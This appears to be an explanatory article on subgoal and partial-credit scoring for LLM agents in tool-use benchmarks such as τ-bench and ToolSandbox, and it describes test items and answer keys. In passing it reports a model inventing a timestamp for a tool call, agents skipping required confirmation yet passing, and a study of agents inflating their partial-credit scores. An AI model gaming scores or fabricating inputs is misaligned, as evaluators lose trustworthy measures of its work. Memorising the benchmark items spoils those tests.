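# Subgoal scoring and partial credit for LLM agents in multi-turn tool-use tasks

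## Multi-turn tool tasks and all-or-nothing scoring

Subgoal scoring gives an AI agent credit for each part of a task it completes. Most agent benchmarks record only whether the agent completed the whole task. An agent here is a language model that sends messages to a user and makes tool calls. In a tool call, the agent names a function and supplies the arguments, and the software around it (the environment) runs the function and returns the result. For example, an agent at an online shop might call one function to look up an order and another to cancel it.

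Many of these tasks are multi-turn. A turn is one exchange between user and agent, and it may contain several tool calls. Customers rarely give all the relevant facts in their first message, so the agent has to ask questions, look things up and work out what the company's rules allow. Researchers measure how well agents do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct outcomes. The usual measure is task success, which is 1 if an attempt meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.

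### A customer-service task from τ-bench

Much of the work on these tasks builds on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a retailer and an airline and has 115 tasks for the retailer and 50 for the airline. One of the retail tasks, involving a customer called Mei Davis, contains all the parts that matter for scoring.

The retailer's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Mei's order includes a pet bed, an office chair and a blue steel water bottle that cost 54.04. The database state is the contents of all these records at a given moment. The agent cannot see the database directly. It has fifteen tools, seven of which can change records. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) listed them all in the preprint of the same paper. One tool finds a customer by name and zip code, another fetches the details of an order, and another hands the conversation to a human.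 The tool for returns takes an order number, a list of item numbers and a payment method for the refund.

The agent also receives a policy document with the company's rules. Under the retail policy, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. The agent must get the customer's confirmation before it makes a return. The return changes the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested", which rules out a later exchange. The tools' code enforces some rules, for instance by returning an error if a payment method does not belong to the customer. Other rules appear only in the document, so the agent has to apply them itself.

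A second language model, the user simulator, plays Mei from written instructions that the agent never sees. In them, Mei wants to return the water bottle and exchange the pet bed and office chair for the cheapest versions, and she should mention both requests together. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know the saving either way. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The simulator sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, and it ends the trial by sending a stop marker. Because the model samples its replies, Mei's wording varies between trials.

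The task is difficult because the brief has Mei ask for two things and the policy permits only one. A good agent notices this, looks up cheaper versions of the bed and chair, and works out that the exchange would save 41.64 while the return would refund 54.04. It tells Mei both figures, gets her agreement and makes the return.

The last part of the task is the answer key, which the agent does not see either. It contains the reference actions, the tool calls that lead to the correct end state. This task has one, a call to the return tool with Mei's order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card's identifier. The key also lists two pieces of information that the agent has to give her, "54.04" and "41.64".

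### From end state to score

When the conversation ends, a program scores the trial (one complete attempt at the task) in four steps:

1. It runs the reference actions on a fresh copy of the database, which produces the correct end state.
2. It compares that state with the one the agent left behind. If they are identical, the action score is 1, otherwise 0.
3. It searches the agent's messages to the user for each required piece of information. If every one appears, the output score is 1, otherwise 0.
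4. It multiplies the two scores.

In the notation of Yao and colleagues:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r \in \{0, 1\}$$

The comparison in step 2 either passes or fails. MASEval's *Tau2*, a third-party reimplementation of the successor benchmark τ²-bench, reduces each database to a hash, a short value that changes if any record changes. A mismatch between two hashes therefore doesn't show how many fields the agent got wrong.

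Yao and colleagues chose to compare end states because competent agents can take very different paths. One agent might look up the order before asking Mei anything, and another might check the chair's price before the bed's. Lookups don't change the database, so this variation does not affect the score. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Matter of TASTE* that many different trajectories (full records of a trial, with its messages, tool calls and results) may be correct, as long as they reach the target state. A test that required one particular sequence of calls would fail good attempts over harmless differences. Comparing end states is also fast and needs no human or model judge.

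It does require each task to have exactly one correct ending. If a brief doesn't say which payment method the customer prefers, the simulator may choose differently from one trial to the next, and an agent that does everything right can end up with a database that doesn't match the answer key. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues drafted each brief, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory and revised the wording until they could find no ambiguity. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked those on which the agent rarely or never succeeded. Some answer keys were still wrong, and other researchers later corrected them.

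A score of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the agent behaved correctly. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent could break the policy by making Mei's return without asking her to confirm it, and still leave the database in the correct state. The check for required information only searches for strings of characters, so an agent that mixed up the two figures and told Mei that the exchange would save her 54.04 would pass it.

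### The additional checks in τ²-bench

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to tasks in which the user also acts. In its new telecom domain, a customer calls about a phone that does not work. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode or restart the phone. The user simulator therefore gets 30 tools, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them.

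These tasks suit a different kind of check, based on assertions. Each task combines small faults, and each fault comes with functions that create it, functions that fix it and assertions that test whether the fix worked. For example, one function turns airplane mode on at the start, a tool call by the user turns it off, and an assertion tests whether the phone's service status is "connected". Such an assertion checks only the condition it names, whereas the database comparison checks every record.

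With this addition τ²-bench has five kinds of check. Each task names the ones that count towards its score, a list that the code calls the reward basis. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechGym*, who used the evaluator unchanged to train voice agents, write the score as a product over that list:

$$R = \prod_{c \in \mathcal{B}} r_c, \qquad r_c \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the task's reward basis and $r_c$ is the result of check $c$. If any check scores 0, the product is 0. A trial that runs out of steps also scores 0, whatever state the database is in.

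Which checks count depends on the domain and on the version of the software. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) documents the reward basis for two releases, v0.2.0 from October 2025 and v1.0.0 from March 2026:

| Check | What it tests | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Database | The final database matches the one the reference actions produce | Retail and airline |
| Communication | The agent's messages contain the required information | Airline; retail only in v0.2.0 |
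| Environment assertions | Named conditions hold in the final state | Telecom |
| Action | The required tool calls appear in the trajectory | 20 of the 114 telecom tasks |
| Natural-language assertions | A language model judges whether a sentence about the conversation is true | Retail in v1.0.0 |

In v1.0.0, 112 of the 114 retail tasks include natural-language assertions (the last row) in their reward basis, but only 40 of those have any assertions written. For the other 72, the database comparison alone determines the score.

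Action checks affect only 20 of the 278 tasks across the three domains. Communication checks counted for the 164 retail and airline tasks in v0.2.0, but only for the 50 airline tasks in v1.0.0. This is consistent with the remark by Keren and colleagues that, in practice, both kinds of check are absent from the main reward in most tasks. They use only the final state.

Accounts of the scoring do not always agree. Barres and colleagues wrote that telecom tasks use only assertions, but 20 of them have action checks in the released code. The documentation of Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version of the benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes airline scoring as a mix of correct tool calls and model-graded goals, and does not mention a database comparison. These discrepancies may matter little in practice, since GPT-5's scores in that version were all within one standard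 error of those on the benchmark's own leaderboard (0.825 against 0.816 on retail, 0.580 against 0.625 on airline, and 0.939 against 0.958 on telecom). Still, the v1.0.0 release also changed some of the tasks, so it is safest to compare agents within a single release.

According to the MASEval documentation, the evaluator runs every check on every completed trial and consults the reward basis only when it combines the results, so even checks that don't count toward the reward can produce a result. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, already reports the share of expected actions that an agent carried out separately from task success. This is a simple form of partial credit, but it again makes the score depend on one particular path, which the end-state comparison was meant to avoid.

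### Repeated trials: pass@k and pass^k

Both the agent and the simulator vary from one trial to the next, so researchers run each task several times and commonly summarize the results in one of two ways. The first, pass@k ("pass at k"), is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a developer can produce several programs, test them all and keep one that works. A customer-service agent gets one chance with each customer, so Yao and colleagues proposed the second, pass^k ("pass hat k"), which is the chance that all k trials succeed.

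If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ is the average over all tasks, and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. The pass^k formula gives the share of those picks in which every trial succeeded, and the pass@k formula gives the share in which at least one did.

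Suppose an agent attempts each of two tasks four times, succeeding three times on the first and once on the second. Four trials form six possible pairs. On the first task, both trials succeed in three of the six pairs, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. On the second task, no pair contains two successes and three pairs contain one, so pass^2 is 0 and pass@2 is 0.5. Averaged over both tasks, pass^2 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 0.75. For k = 1, both measures equal the success rate, 0.5.

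The gap between the measures can be large. In the original experiments, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was below 25%. By May 2026, Keren and colleagues reported higher success rates, between 0.82 and 0.94, for Gemini 3 Flash across the three domains of τ²-bench.

Repeating trials shows how often an agent fails but not how any one trial failed, because both formulas take only the count of successes as input.

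### Two failures with the same score

Two hypothetical agents attempt Mei's task and fail. The first reads her opening message, apologizes and transfers her to a human without looking up or changing anything.

The second finds her account and her order, sees that the policy allows only one of her two requests, and prices the cheaper bed and chair. It tells her that she would save 54.04 with the return and 41.64 with the exchange. Mei chooses the return and asks for the refund on her credit card. The agent calls the right tool with the right order number and item, but for the payment method it enters a gift card, which we'll assume is also on her account. This mistake is realistic, since Yao and colleagues read through failed retail trials and found that agents repeatedly called the right tool with a wrong argument.

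For the first agent, the database comparison and the search for required information both return 0. For the second, the database differs from the correct one in a single field, so the comparison again returns 0. The search returns 1 because Mei heard both figures, but the product of the two scores is still 0. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) describes task success as "a single bit" that does not show where a trajectory broke. Both agents score 0 here, although one needs a fix to a single argument and the other never began the task. Subgoal scoring is meant to show that difference.

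## What counts as a subgoal

A subgoal is a condition that every correct solution to the task must meet and that an evaluator can check without first deciding whether the agent completed the whole task. In Mei Davis's case, "the refund goes to her credit card" is a subgoal because any other refund method is wrong and a program can read the payment method from the order record.

To state necessity exactly, let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of all correct trajectories for a task, and let $g(\tau)$ be 1 if trajectory $\tau$ meets condition $g$ and 0 otherwise. The condition is necessary if

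$$g(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{for every } \tau \in \mathcal{C}$$

A condition is not a subgoal if any correct trajectory misses it. For example, "The agent prices the pet bed before the office chair" is not a subgoal, because the opposite order works equally well.

Because each subgoal is checked separately, it must leave evidence of its own. A good agent presumably understands that the policy allows only one of Mei's requests, but no record shows what a model understood, so an evaluator can instead check whether the agent told her. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for web agents whose instructions change partway through a task, has similar rules for the stages that trigger the user's next instruction. A stage should describe progress on the task rather than one particular way of using the website, and the checker must be able to recognize it from the current page alone.

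### Reference actions, steps, requests and rubric items

Several other units of a task look like subgoals but can fail the necessity test.

A reference action is a tool call listed in the answer key. It counts as a subgoal only if every correct solution needs it. The call that returns Mei's water bottle qualifies because the retailer has only one tool for returns. A step is anything the agent does during the task, and most steps are optional.

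A user's request also differs from a subgoal. An agent that carried out Mei's exchange would satisfy the request but fail the task. Tasks can also include subgoals that no user asks for, such as getting confirmation before changing an order.

Quality rubrics grade a conversation on general traits. *T1-Bench* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) has a language model rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and coherence. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) uses five aspects, including efficiency and adaptability. These traits are matters of degree, and a slow or clumsy agent can still complete a task. High ratings also don't guarantee success. In T1-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.98 out of 5 for helpfulness, but its chance of passing three trials in a row was only 34.48%. Some rubric items are closer to subgoals, such as "correctness" in ToolTurns, which concerns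 whether the final answer is right.

### Five kinds of subgoal

The conditions that pass both tests fall into five kinds, and each needs different evidence. Mei's task can illustrate all of them:

| Kind | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the database | The order's status is "return requested" and the refund goes to the credit card | A copy of the database at the relevant moment |
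| Required tool call with its arguments | The agent calls the return tool with the bottle's item number | The log of tool calls, with arguments and results |
| Order between events | Mei agrees before the agent makes the return | Messages and tool calls in a single sequence |
| Information given to the user | The agent tells Mei that she would save 54.04 or 41.64 | The agent's messages to the user |
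| Prohibition | The agent does not exchange the bed or the chair | The complete trajectory, or copies of the database from before and after |

Defining a subgoal as a condition on the database gives the agent the most freedom, but it also leaves the most unchecked, such as whether Mei agreed to the return.

Prohibitions need more evidence than the other kinds of subgoal because showing that an agent never did something requires the whole record, while one matching tool call is enough to show that it made the call.

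### Sending a message while cellular service is off

The best-known scheme of this type comes from *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2025). The agent acts as an assistant on a simulated phone, with 34 tools for contacts, messages, reminders, settings and so on. Each of the 1,032 test scenarios has hand-written milestones (events that must happen), minefields (events that must not happen), or both.

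In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message but the phone's cellular service is off. The user doesn't mention this. If the agent tries to send the message anyway, the tool returns a connection error, and the agent has to work out that it should change the setting and try again. The scenario has four milestones:

1. The cellular setting in the database changes to "true".
2. The agent calls `search_contacts` with the correct arguments.
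3. The agent calls `send_message` with the correct arguments.
4. The message database contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text.

Milestones 1 and 2 can happen in either order, but both must come before milestone 3, which must come before milestone 4. Lu and colleagues represent such constraints as a directed acyclic graph, a set of arrows from earlier events to later ones that never loops back. The evaluator looks for the best match between the milestones and the turns of the trajectory. In the published example, the agent first tries to send the message while the service is still off. This doesn't lower the score, because the second attempt matches the milestone.

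Milestone 1 is necessary because the sending tool does not work without cellular service. It is also well phrased, because the agent can meet it however it discovers the problem, and whether or not it first has to turn off low battery mode, which blocks the cellular setting in some scenarios. Milestone 4 is the user's goal itself, and the loose match on the text allows for differences in wording.

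If `send_message` is the only tool that can add a sent message to the database, milestone 3 is necessary, but any agent that meets milestone 4 has already met it, so a single success counts twice. Lu and colleagues seem to have avoided this in most scenarios. They note that database milestones usually replace milestones for calls that change the state, and `send_message` is not among the 17 tools in their count of milestones by tool.

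Milestone 2 is the doubtful one, because the agent needs the recipient's number but may be able to get it without calling `search_contacts`. The user might know the number and state it, or the agent might use ToolSandbox's `search_messages` tool to find it in an earlier message from the same person. An agent that got the number in either way and sent the right text would have done everything the user wanted without meeting milestone 2.

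The benchmark's design closes off some of these routes. The user simulator's instructions include a "knowledge boundary", which lists what the simulated user does and does not know and can be written to stop it from supplying the number. Each domain has a single search tool, so there is only one way to search the contacts. Whether the message history offers another route depends on what the scenario's database contains and which tools the agent has. The tools vary because Lu and colleagues run scenarios with different numbers of extra "distraction" tools. A milestone that is necessary when the agent has only the essential tools could become unnecessary when it has all 34.

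A mistake in choosing milestones affects the score. ToolSandbox averages the similarity between each milestone and its best match, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that met milestones 1, 3 and 4 and got the number elsewhere would score 0.75 on a task it had completed. *ASTRA-bench* (Xiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a successor built on ToolSandbox with 2,413 scenarios, uses the same kind of scoring. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) converts the similarity scores from that benchmark into passes and failures with a threshold of 0.8. Under that rule, the agent that scored 0.75 would fail because of one unnecessary milestone out of four.

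There are three ways to repair milestone 2. The first is to delete it, since milestone 4 already catches a wrong number, but the evaluator could then no longer distinguish an agent that never found the number from one that found it and failed to send the message. The second is to widen it to "the agent obtains the number from the contacts, the messages or the user". The third is to change the scenario so that the contacts are the only source of the number.

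### Alternative routes and look-ups

The same problem arises whenever two valid methods lead to the same end state. Suppose a user wants a reminder tied to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the reminder tool accepts only a latitude and longitude. One agent might search for the coordinates while another recalls them. Lu and colleagues found that larger models tended to recall the coordinates of famous places, while smaller models were more likely to use tools. If the subgoal were a call to the search tool, the larger models would lose credit even when they recalled the coordinates correctly. A condition on the database ("the reminder has the right coordinates") scores both agents by the same standard. According to *DynSTEER* (2026), most evaluators of trajectories still rely on a single reference path.

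Conditions on the database can't measure progress on a task that doesn't change the database. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) describes another ToolSandbox scenario, in which the user asks for the current temperature. The subgoals are a call to the weather tool for the current location and a message that gives the user the temperature. Requiring the call is reasonable here because today's weather can't be in the model's training data, unlike the location of a bridge, which may be, and ToolSandbox has only one tool for looking it up.

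Harder cases arise when the agent could have reached the right end state by luck. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants a refund for a duplicate charge. The agent should verify that the charge is a duplicate and eligible for a refund, and that the amount is right. An agent that skips these checks may still refund the correct charge and leave the database in the correct state.

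Are the checks subgoals? That depends on what counts as a correct solution. If a correct solution is any that produces the right end state, they are not, because an agent can succeed without them. Lin and colleagues take the stricter view that an action is correct only if the agent had the evidence for it beforehand. In their benchmark, SafeActBench, each action $a$ that changes something has a set of requirements $\mathcal{R}(a)$, and

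$$\text{Supported}(a) \iff \text{every } r \in \mathcal{R}(a) \text{ is established before } a$$

For a shop that handles real money the stricter view seems right, since an agent that guesses correctly today may guess wrongly tomorrow.

This definition avoids most of the trouble with milestone 2 because it requires the agent to learn a fact rather than make a particular call. The agent may learn the fact from the task description or any valid observation, and it may gather facts in any order that respects the dependencies between actions. However, the evidence must be about the right record. Reading that charge C1 is for $49.99 does not establish the amount of charge C2, even if the two amounts are equal. The evaluator therefore keeps a ledger that links each fact to its source and to the record it describes.

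### Refusals and impossible tasks

Sometimes the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund for a charge that turns out not to be a duplicate. The correct end state is then the same as the starting state, so an agent that does nothing will match it. Doing nothing also satisfies a subgoal that only forbids the refund.

SafeActBench has 175 cases of this type, which Lin and colleagues call "investigated non-action". To pass, the agent must complete the investigation that shows why it should not act, and then stop without changing anything. The ten combinations of model and software tested passed 34.3% to 72.6% of these cases. In a separate set of 86 cases, the same systems only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, and they were right 77.9% to 97.7% of the time.

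The necessity test still applies to each part of the investigation. Suppose an order is both too old to return and already refunded. An agent that discovers either fact has enough reason to refuse, so requiring both look-ups as subgoals would be too strict. A better subgoal would be "The agent establishes at least one valid ground for refusal."

In an impossible task, the agent lacks something it needs, whereas in a refusal, a rule forbids the action. ToolSandbox has 224 impossible scenarios, made by withholding a tool. In one, the agent has a tool for calculating the difference between two times but none for finding the current time. Any call to the calculator would have to use an invented time, so the scenario has a minefield on that call. GPT-4 made up the current time and called the tool anyway.

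A minefield overrides everything else the agent did. If $s_{+}$ is the similarity to the milestones and $s_{-}$ is the similarity to the minefields, the score is:

$$s = s_{+} \times \mathbb{I}(s_{-} = 0)$$

The last term is 1 if the trajectory does not match a minefield at all and 0 otherwise, which is why GPT-4 scored 0 for the scenario.

A minefield needs to be checked as carefully as a milestone, because it is valid only if no correct solution contains the forbidden event. The calculator scenario works only if the simulated user cannot tell the agent the time, since an agent that had the time could sensibly call the calculator.

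Minefields also reward inaction. Mistral-7B scored 76.8 out of 100 on the impossible scenarios, the highest of the 13 models tested, but only 9.5 on scenarios that required several tool calls. GPT-4o, which had the best overall average, scored 42.0 on the impossible ones. Lu and colleagues describe the weak models' high scores as a "side effect", because a model that rarely manages to call any tool will rarely call a forbidden one. The agent that transferred Mei to a human without looking anything up would also obey the prohibition on exchanging her items. Prohibitions are real requirements, but an agent meets them before it has done any work, so on their own they are poor evidence of progress.

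### Strict and loose definitions in three benchmarks

Benchmark designers have drawn the line in different places, and each choice penalizes some agents wrongly.

*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu et al., 2026) tests agents that watch a short first-person video and then help a simulated user with a task such as shopping. A typical instruction is to check whether the wine in the video costs more than $100 and, if so, add the cheapest sweet wine of the same origin to the cart. Human annotators list the key tool calls for each task, including the necessary look-ups. To succeed, an agent must make all of those calls and leave the database in the correct state, but it can make extra look-ups without penalty. The benchmark also reports the share of key calls made, as a measure of partial progress.

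This rule catches agents that guess, but it can also fail agents that found the same facts another way. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received all the instructions at once, it reached the correct database state in 52.65% of tasks but passed both checks in only 41.60%. In about a fifth of the tasks with a correct end state, at least one key call was missing. These figures don't distinguish agents that guessed correctly from agents that took another valid route. The search tools accept partial names, so two different queries can return the same product, but a literal comparison of arguments would count only one of them.

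Liu and colleagues reduce the risk by asking about attributes that the video does not show, so the agent has to look something up. Their two annotators agreed 96.92% of the time, which suggests that the lists aren't arbitrary, although both annotators could have settled on the most obvious route and overlooked a less obvious one.

T1-Bench is stricter. Its agents search for and book things like flights, hotels and restaurants, sometimes across several domains in one conversation. To pass, an agent must make every reference call, supply every reference parameter and reproduce every reference output exactly. If the reference solution searches for Chicago hotels with a pool, an agent that retrieves all Chicago hotels and picks out the ones with pools would fail on both the parameters and the output, even though it could book the same room for the customer.

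Requiring everything at once lowers scores substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 made 95.08% of the reference calls and reproduced 79.00% of the outputs, but its chance of passing at least one of three trials was 50.67%. Every model scored zero on the tasks that span 8 or 11 domains. Winata and colleagues attribute this to the added complexity, and the tasks are certainly harder. But they also wrote these tasks to be more abstract, so that the agent has to resolve ambiguities and infer what the user wants, and such tasks probably allow more valid solutions than the reference contains. We therefore can't tell from the zero scores how much of the failure is due to the agents and how much to the matching rule.

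ToolTurns, by contrast, has no reference calls. Each conversation contains a vague opening request from the user and two follow-ups. Each of these three requests is a subtask, and a language model judges whether the agent fully met the user's need. The best agent resolved 69.6% of requests and completed 39.8% of full conversations.

An agent isn't penalized here for taking an unusual route, but the unit is too large, so the weakness of all-or-nothing scoring returns on a smaller scale. In one conversation, the user starts by saying they have heard that "a big game" is coming up and want to know when it is. The agent has to find out that the user means the Lakers, choose from 48 API endpoints and report the date. An agent that does all of this correctly except for misreading the date gets the same 0 as one that never asked which sport the user had in mind.

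Dividing a conversation by request can also penalize an agent for reusing earlier results, because the judge receives only the part of the conversation for the request it is scoring. If the agent answers a follow-up with a result it retrieved for the opening request, the judge doesn't have the evidence for that answer, and a strict judge might reject it. Agents are also harder to compare, because the simulator writes the follow-ups during the conversation, partly in response to what the agent has said. Two agents given the same opening request can therefore face different second and third subtasks, whereas ToolSandbox's milestones are the same for every agent that attempts a scenario.

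## Writing the subgoals for a benchmark task

Benchmark developers can write subgoals by hand, convert them from an existing answer key, or have a language model generate them from the task's instructions. These methods differ in how much expert time they take and in the mistakes they tend to produce. All three depend on the benchmark's definition of a correct solution, and recent audits have found errors in many answer keys.

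### Writing subgoals by hand

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentBoard*, a benchmark of 1,013 environments ranging from household chores in a text simulation to web browsing and spreadsheets. They labelled the subgoals for many of these environments themselves. In one chore, the agent has to put a clean egg in the microwave. The subgoals are to open the fridge, take out an egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. A program checks each subgoal by matching a text pattern against the current state. When the agent opens the fridge, its progress (the share of subgoals met) rises from 0 to 0.25.

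These subgoals are necessary only if all the eggs are in the fridge. If there were another egg on the counter, an agent could finish the chore without opening the fridge. To prevent such cases, Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of the original problems so that each goal had exactly one sequence of subgoals. For a set of simulated science experiments, they also rewrote the instructions on which tools to use and which rooms to explore. Agents can still take detours between subgoals, but there is no longer a valid way to skip one.

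This makes the subgoals valid, but it removes tasks with several good solutions, and the longer instructions reveal part of the plan. It would also be harder to do for a customer-service task, where a customer with two requests may not mind which is handled first.

Some of the environments already had subgoals, but these weren't always suitable for partial credit. Ma and colleagues found that the subgoals for the science experiments were too sparse and too unevenly weighted to reflect how well a model was doing, so they wrote new ones.

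ToolSandbox used a more elaborate process with two in-house experts. One wrote each scenario, including the starting database, the user's first message, and the milestones and minefields. The other played the agent, seeing only the messages an agent would see, and tried to complete the task. Lu and colleagues then ran at least four rounds of tests with several models and checked the milestones against both correct and incorrect trajectories. These tests are valuable because an unnecessary milestone is easiest to notice when an agent completes the task without it.

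To save work, the first expert started from simple "seed" scenarios. In one, the user asks for a reminder to buy chocolate milk and gives the exact timestamp, latitude and longitude, so the agent needs only one tool call and the milestone is trivial to write. The expert then made harder versions, in which the user might ask for "tomorrow 5PM" at a named shop, or the phone's wifi might be off. Rephrased versions of a request could reuse the same milestones. This approach helps explain how such a small team produced so many scenarios, but a mistake in one seed can spread to every scenario built from it.

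Even so, Lu and colleagues list the labour of writing milestones as their first limitation. Writing them, especially the intermediate ones, takes detailed knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision. Lu and colleagues suggest that a much larger benchmark would need a simpler or automatic method.

### Converting an existing answer key

Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this labour in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* by reusing other benchmarks' answer keys. Their framework, TED, turns every subgoal into a grading note, one plain sentence such as "Agent should enable WiFi". A language-model judge checks each note against the trajectory. Because a note can describe a tool call, a database change or a message to the user, the same format works for benchmarks that would otherwise each need their own checking code.

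For 21 airline and 25 retail tasks from τ²-bench, Chong and colleagues used the existing natural-language assertions directly because they were close enough to grading notes.

GPT-4.1 rewrote the milestones of 37 ToolSandbox scenarios as notes. Its prompt contains a description of the scenario, the details of each milestone and the arrows that fix their order. It also includes instructions to name the relevant tools, express order with words like "before" and "after", and split complex milestones into several notes. One sample note in the prompt, "Agent should enable cellular service before sending message", combines a milestone from the text-message scenario with the arrow that follows it. People then reviewed and corrected the notes.

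In a scenario called `modify_contact_with_message_recency`, the user wants to change the phone number of the person they last messaged. Chong and colleagues printed the five resulting notes without the original milestones, but the rules in the prompt suggest what kind of milestone each one came from:

| Grading note (shortened) | Probable source |
|---|---|
| 1. Call `get_current_timestamp` | Tool-call milestone |
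| 2. Call `search_contacts` to find the contact | Tool-call milestone |
| 3. After getting the time, call `search_messages` to find whom the user last messaged | Tool-call milestone and an arrow |
| 4. After identifying the person as Homer S., change the number to +10293847563 | Database milestone and an arrow |
| 5. After changing the number, tell the user about it | Message milestone and an arrow |

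Notes 4 and 5 cover what the user wanted. The other three describe one way of doing it, and they are necessary only if the tools allow no other. If the agent can retrieve the user's messages with their dates, it could pick the latest one without knowing the current time. It would fail note 1, and a strict judge would also fail it on note 3, because it did not look up the time before searching. The agent would then score 3 out of 5 despite completing the task.

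The original milestones may have had the same weakness, but the conversion makes it worse. In ToolSandbox, the arrows only limit which turns can match which milestones, so an agent that never looked up the time could still get full credit for its message search. When the note's wording includes the order, one omission can make the agent fail two notes.

Other published notes have different problems, even after human review:

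- **Duplicates.** In a scenario about finding the user's current city, one note requires the agent to enable WiFi and another requires it to enable WiFi after turning off low battery mode. Location services also appear twice. These settings therefore count for more than the rest of the task.
- **Merged conditions.** In another scenario, the agent changes two contacts from "friend" to "enemy" and later changes them back. The first change has a separate note for each contact, but a single note covers both contacts for the change back. An agent that restores only one of them gets no credit for it.
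- **Missing conditions.** The currency-conversion scenario has a single note, which requires the right tool call with the right arguments. An agent could make the call, tell the user the wrong amount and still meet every subgoal. The note may omit the amount because exchange rates change.

TED also drops ToolSandbox's minefields. An agent that updated Homer's number and deleted another contact along the way would therefore still get full marks.

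### Generating a checklist from the instructions

If a benchmark has no subgoals to convert, a language model can write a checklist of them from the task's instructions. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) is mainly about agents that inflate their partial-credit scores, but it also includes a rare measurement of how accurate such checklists are. Yang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a checklist for each task from the instructions alone, then compared it with the three to five hidden conditions that already defined progress on that task. Of 79 conditions, 49 (62%) matched a checklist item one to one. Another 21 (27%) were merged, split or only indirectly related to the items, and 9 (11%) were absent or implicit.

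A missing condition does the most harm, because an agent can ignore that requirement without losing credit. Merging two conditions into one item makes the score coarser. In Mei Davis's task, for example, a model might write "return the bottle with a refund to the credit card" as one item. The agent that made the return but chose a gift card would then get no credit for the return. For ordinary partial attempts, though, scores based on these checklists were off by only 0.041 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tasks were small and artificial, so checklists for messier tasks may well be less accurate.

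It also matters when the model writes the checklist. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) examined LiveMCPBench, a tool-use benchmark whose default scorer has a model write new criteria every time it grades a task. In 23 runs of the same agent on the same 95 tasks, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behaviour and the judge's verdicts also varied between runs, so we can't tell how much of the spread comes from the criteria. Writing each checklist once and reusing it would remove the criteria as a source of variation.

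Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, do this and constrain the model in several other ways. People write a set of general rules once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then applies them to each task. The model sees the task's instructions and the benchmark's official tests. It doesn't see any attempts or the reference solution, which might lead it to favour one particular route. The process has four steps:

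1. The model writes the checklist items and attaches a word-for-word quote from the instructions to each.
2. It labels each item by how an evaluator could check it. An existing test may already cover the item, someone could write a new automatic test for it, or it may need a judgment.
3. A program rejects any item whose quote does not appear in the instructions or whose test doesn't exist.
4. A second model reads the record of an attempt and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". It abstains if the record doesn't contain enough evidence to decide.

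For 87 tasks, this produced 713 items, with a median of 8 per task. Existing tests covered 82.3% of them, and only 2.8% needed a judgment. The score ignores abstentions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of "yes" items}}{\text{number of "yes" items} + \text{number of "no" items}}$$

If an attempt gets five yeses, one no and two abstentions, its score is 5/6, or 0.83. Counting the abstentions as failures would lower it to 5/8, or 0.63, and penalize the agent for gaps in the record. But excluding abstentions means a high score can rest on very few items, so Qin and colleagues also report the share of items the judge could decide.

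The grounded checklists were tested on 4,455 attempts from SkillsBench, a benchmark in which agents work on computing tasks with or without written guidance. The first measure was AUC, the chance that a random attempt that passed the official tests scores higher than a random one that failed, so guessing would give 0.5. The checklists reached 0.689, compared with 0.619 when the same judge gave each attempt a single overall rating. Using the same five general questions for every task gave 0.613, and TICK, an earlier method that also generates a checklist for each task, gave 0.610 at best. The evidence for the method is modest, because the gain in the paired comparison with the overall rating was 0.056, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.002 to 0.118, which includes zero.

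Qin and colleagues also had five people compare attempts at the same task, using 96 attempts in total. The grounded checklists agreed with their preferences 73.0% of the time, compared with 69.1% for TICK and 61.3% for the overall rating. Most of the improvement over the overall rating seems to come from having a task-specific checklist, and less of it from the quotes and test links.

The quotes show that each item has a basis in the instructions, but not that the checklist is complete. In one SkillsBench attempt, the record supported all nine items, but the official tests rejected the file the agent saved. The problem was worse on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs. The judge abstained on 42.1% of the items, and 58 of 74 pairs of one successful and one failed attempt had the same score for both attempts.

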